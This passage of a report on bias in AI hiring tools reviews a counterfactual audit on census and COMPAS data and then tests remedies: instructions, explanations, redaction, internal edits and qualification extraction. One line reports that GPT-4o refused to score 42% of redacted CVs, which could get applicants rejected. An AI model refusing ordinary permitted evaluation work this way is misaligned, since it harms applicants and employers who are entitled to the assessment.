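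Barach trained one logistic regression on the Adult census data on income and another on COMPAS, a file of criminal defendants used to study predictions of reoffending. These models were substitutes for a hiring system, and neither dataset contains hiring records. On Adult, reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts found 55% of the people the model had rejected because of protected features, compared with 6% for a random review.

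That comparison is partly circular, because the same calculation defines which people were harmed and ranks them for review. The comparison shows that the ranking is efficient, but not that the method finds discrimination that a court or an independent reviewer would recognise.

The baseline also looks doubtful. The audit flagged 8.0% of decisions on Adult, but only 0.9% were harmful rejections. In the rest, someone who had passed would have failed after the change, which should seldom happen if the change moves everyone to an advantaged group. This is probably because Barach treats people aged 40 or over as disadvantaged, although older workers in income data usually earn more.

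The explanations can also be incomplete. One applicant scored 28.1 and would have scored 66.3 after the change, a difference of about 38 points. The three factors listed as reasons add up to only 21.5 points, because they come from a simplified linear copy of the model. An employer that gave the applicant this list would leave over 40% of the difference unexplained.

Correcting every flagged decision raised the ratio of women's to men's selection rates from 0.08 to 0.45. The ratio stayed far below 0.8 because features such as education and working hours acted as proxies for sex. The method is harder to apply to CVs because someone has to write a neutral version of each applicant's text and run both versions enough times to distinguish the shift from random variation. It is most practical for rejected applicants who scored just below the cut-off.

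### Do redaction and instructions work?

The simplest remedy is to add an instruction to ignore personal details. Hoffstedde and colleagues told the models, in Japanese, to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely. This reduced the advantage for women's names by 0.02 points, which could be due to chance. They tried only one wording, so another might do better, but an employer shouldn't assume that an instruction works without testing it.

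Asking a model to explain its scores doesn't reliably reduce the differences between groups. When Tan and colleagues had models explain each score, the average gap between the best and worst groups' rates of reaching the top score rose from 6.3 to 7.2 percentage points. The gap narrowed for some models and widened for others, with no statistically significant pattern.

Redaction, which removes details before the model receives the CV, seemed to work better in the Japanese experiment. Software replaced every name with a placeholder, and almost the whole advantage for women disappeared. The women's and men's versions differed only in the name, so removing it made them identical. The result shows that the software found the names and that the names had caused the gap, but not that a real CV is free of clues to gender once the name is gone.

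Tan and colleagues tested whether Gemini 3 Flash could infer a candidate's ethnicity and sex from the extra section of a CV. When that section listed only languages, the model identified ethnicity almost perfectly but did little better than guessing on sex. As the researchers added activities, volunteering and hobbies, its F1 score for sex, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, rose from 0.47 to 0.98.

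Redaction can also cause new problems. GPT-4o refused to assess 42% of the Japanese CVs with placeholders. If a hiring system treats a refusal as a low score, redacting a CV could get the applicant rejected. Removing all dates would hide age, but also how recent someone's experience is. It is better to replace "2009–2019" with "ten years as a warehouse supervisor".

Karvonen and Marks instead changed the models' internal calculations, which left little bias in any of the four models, even with realistic prompts. This requires access to the model's internals, which employers who rent a model through a vendor usually don't have.

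An employer can also have the model extract only the qualifications the job requires and score those. This keeps hobbies and family details out of the final score, but the extraction can fail. When Roy and colleagues had models check CVs against a list, the models reliably found added qualifications, but the share of missing required qualifications they detected ranged from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An employer should therefore run the paired test on the complete system, including redaction and extraction, and check a sample of the extracted qualifications against the original CVs.
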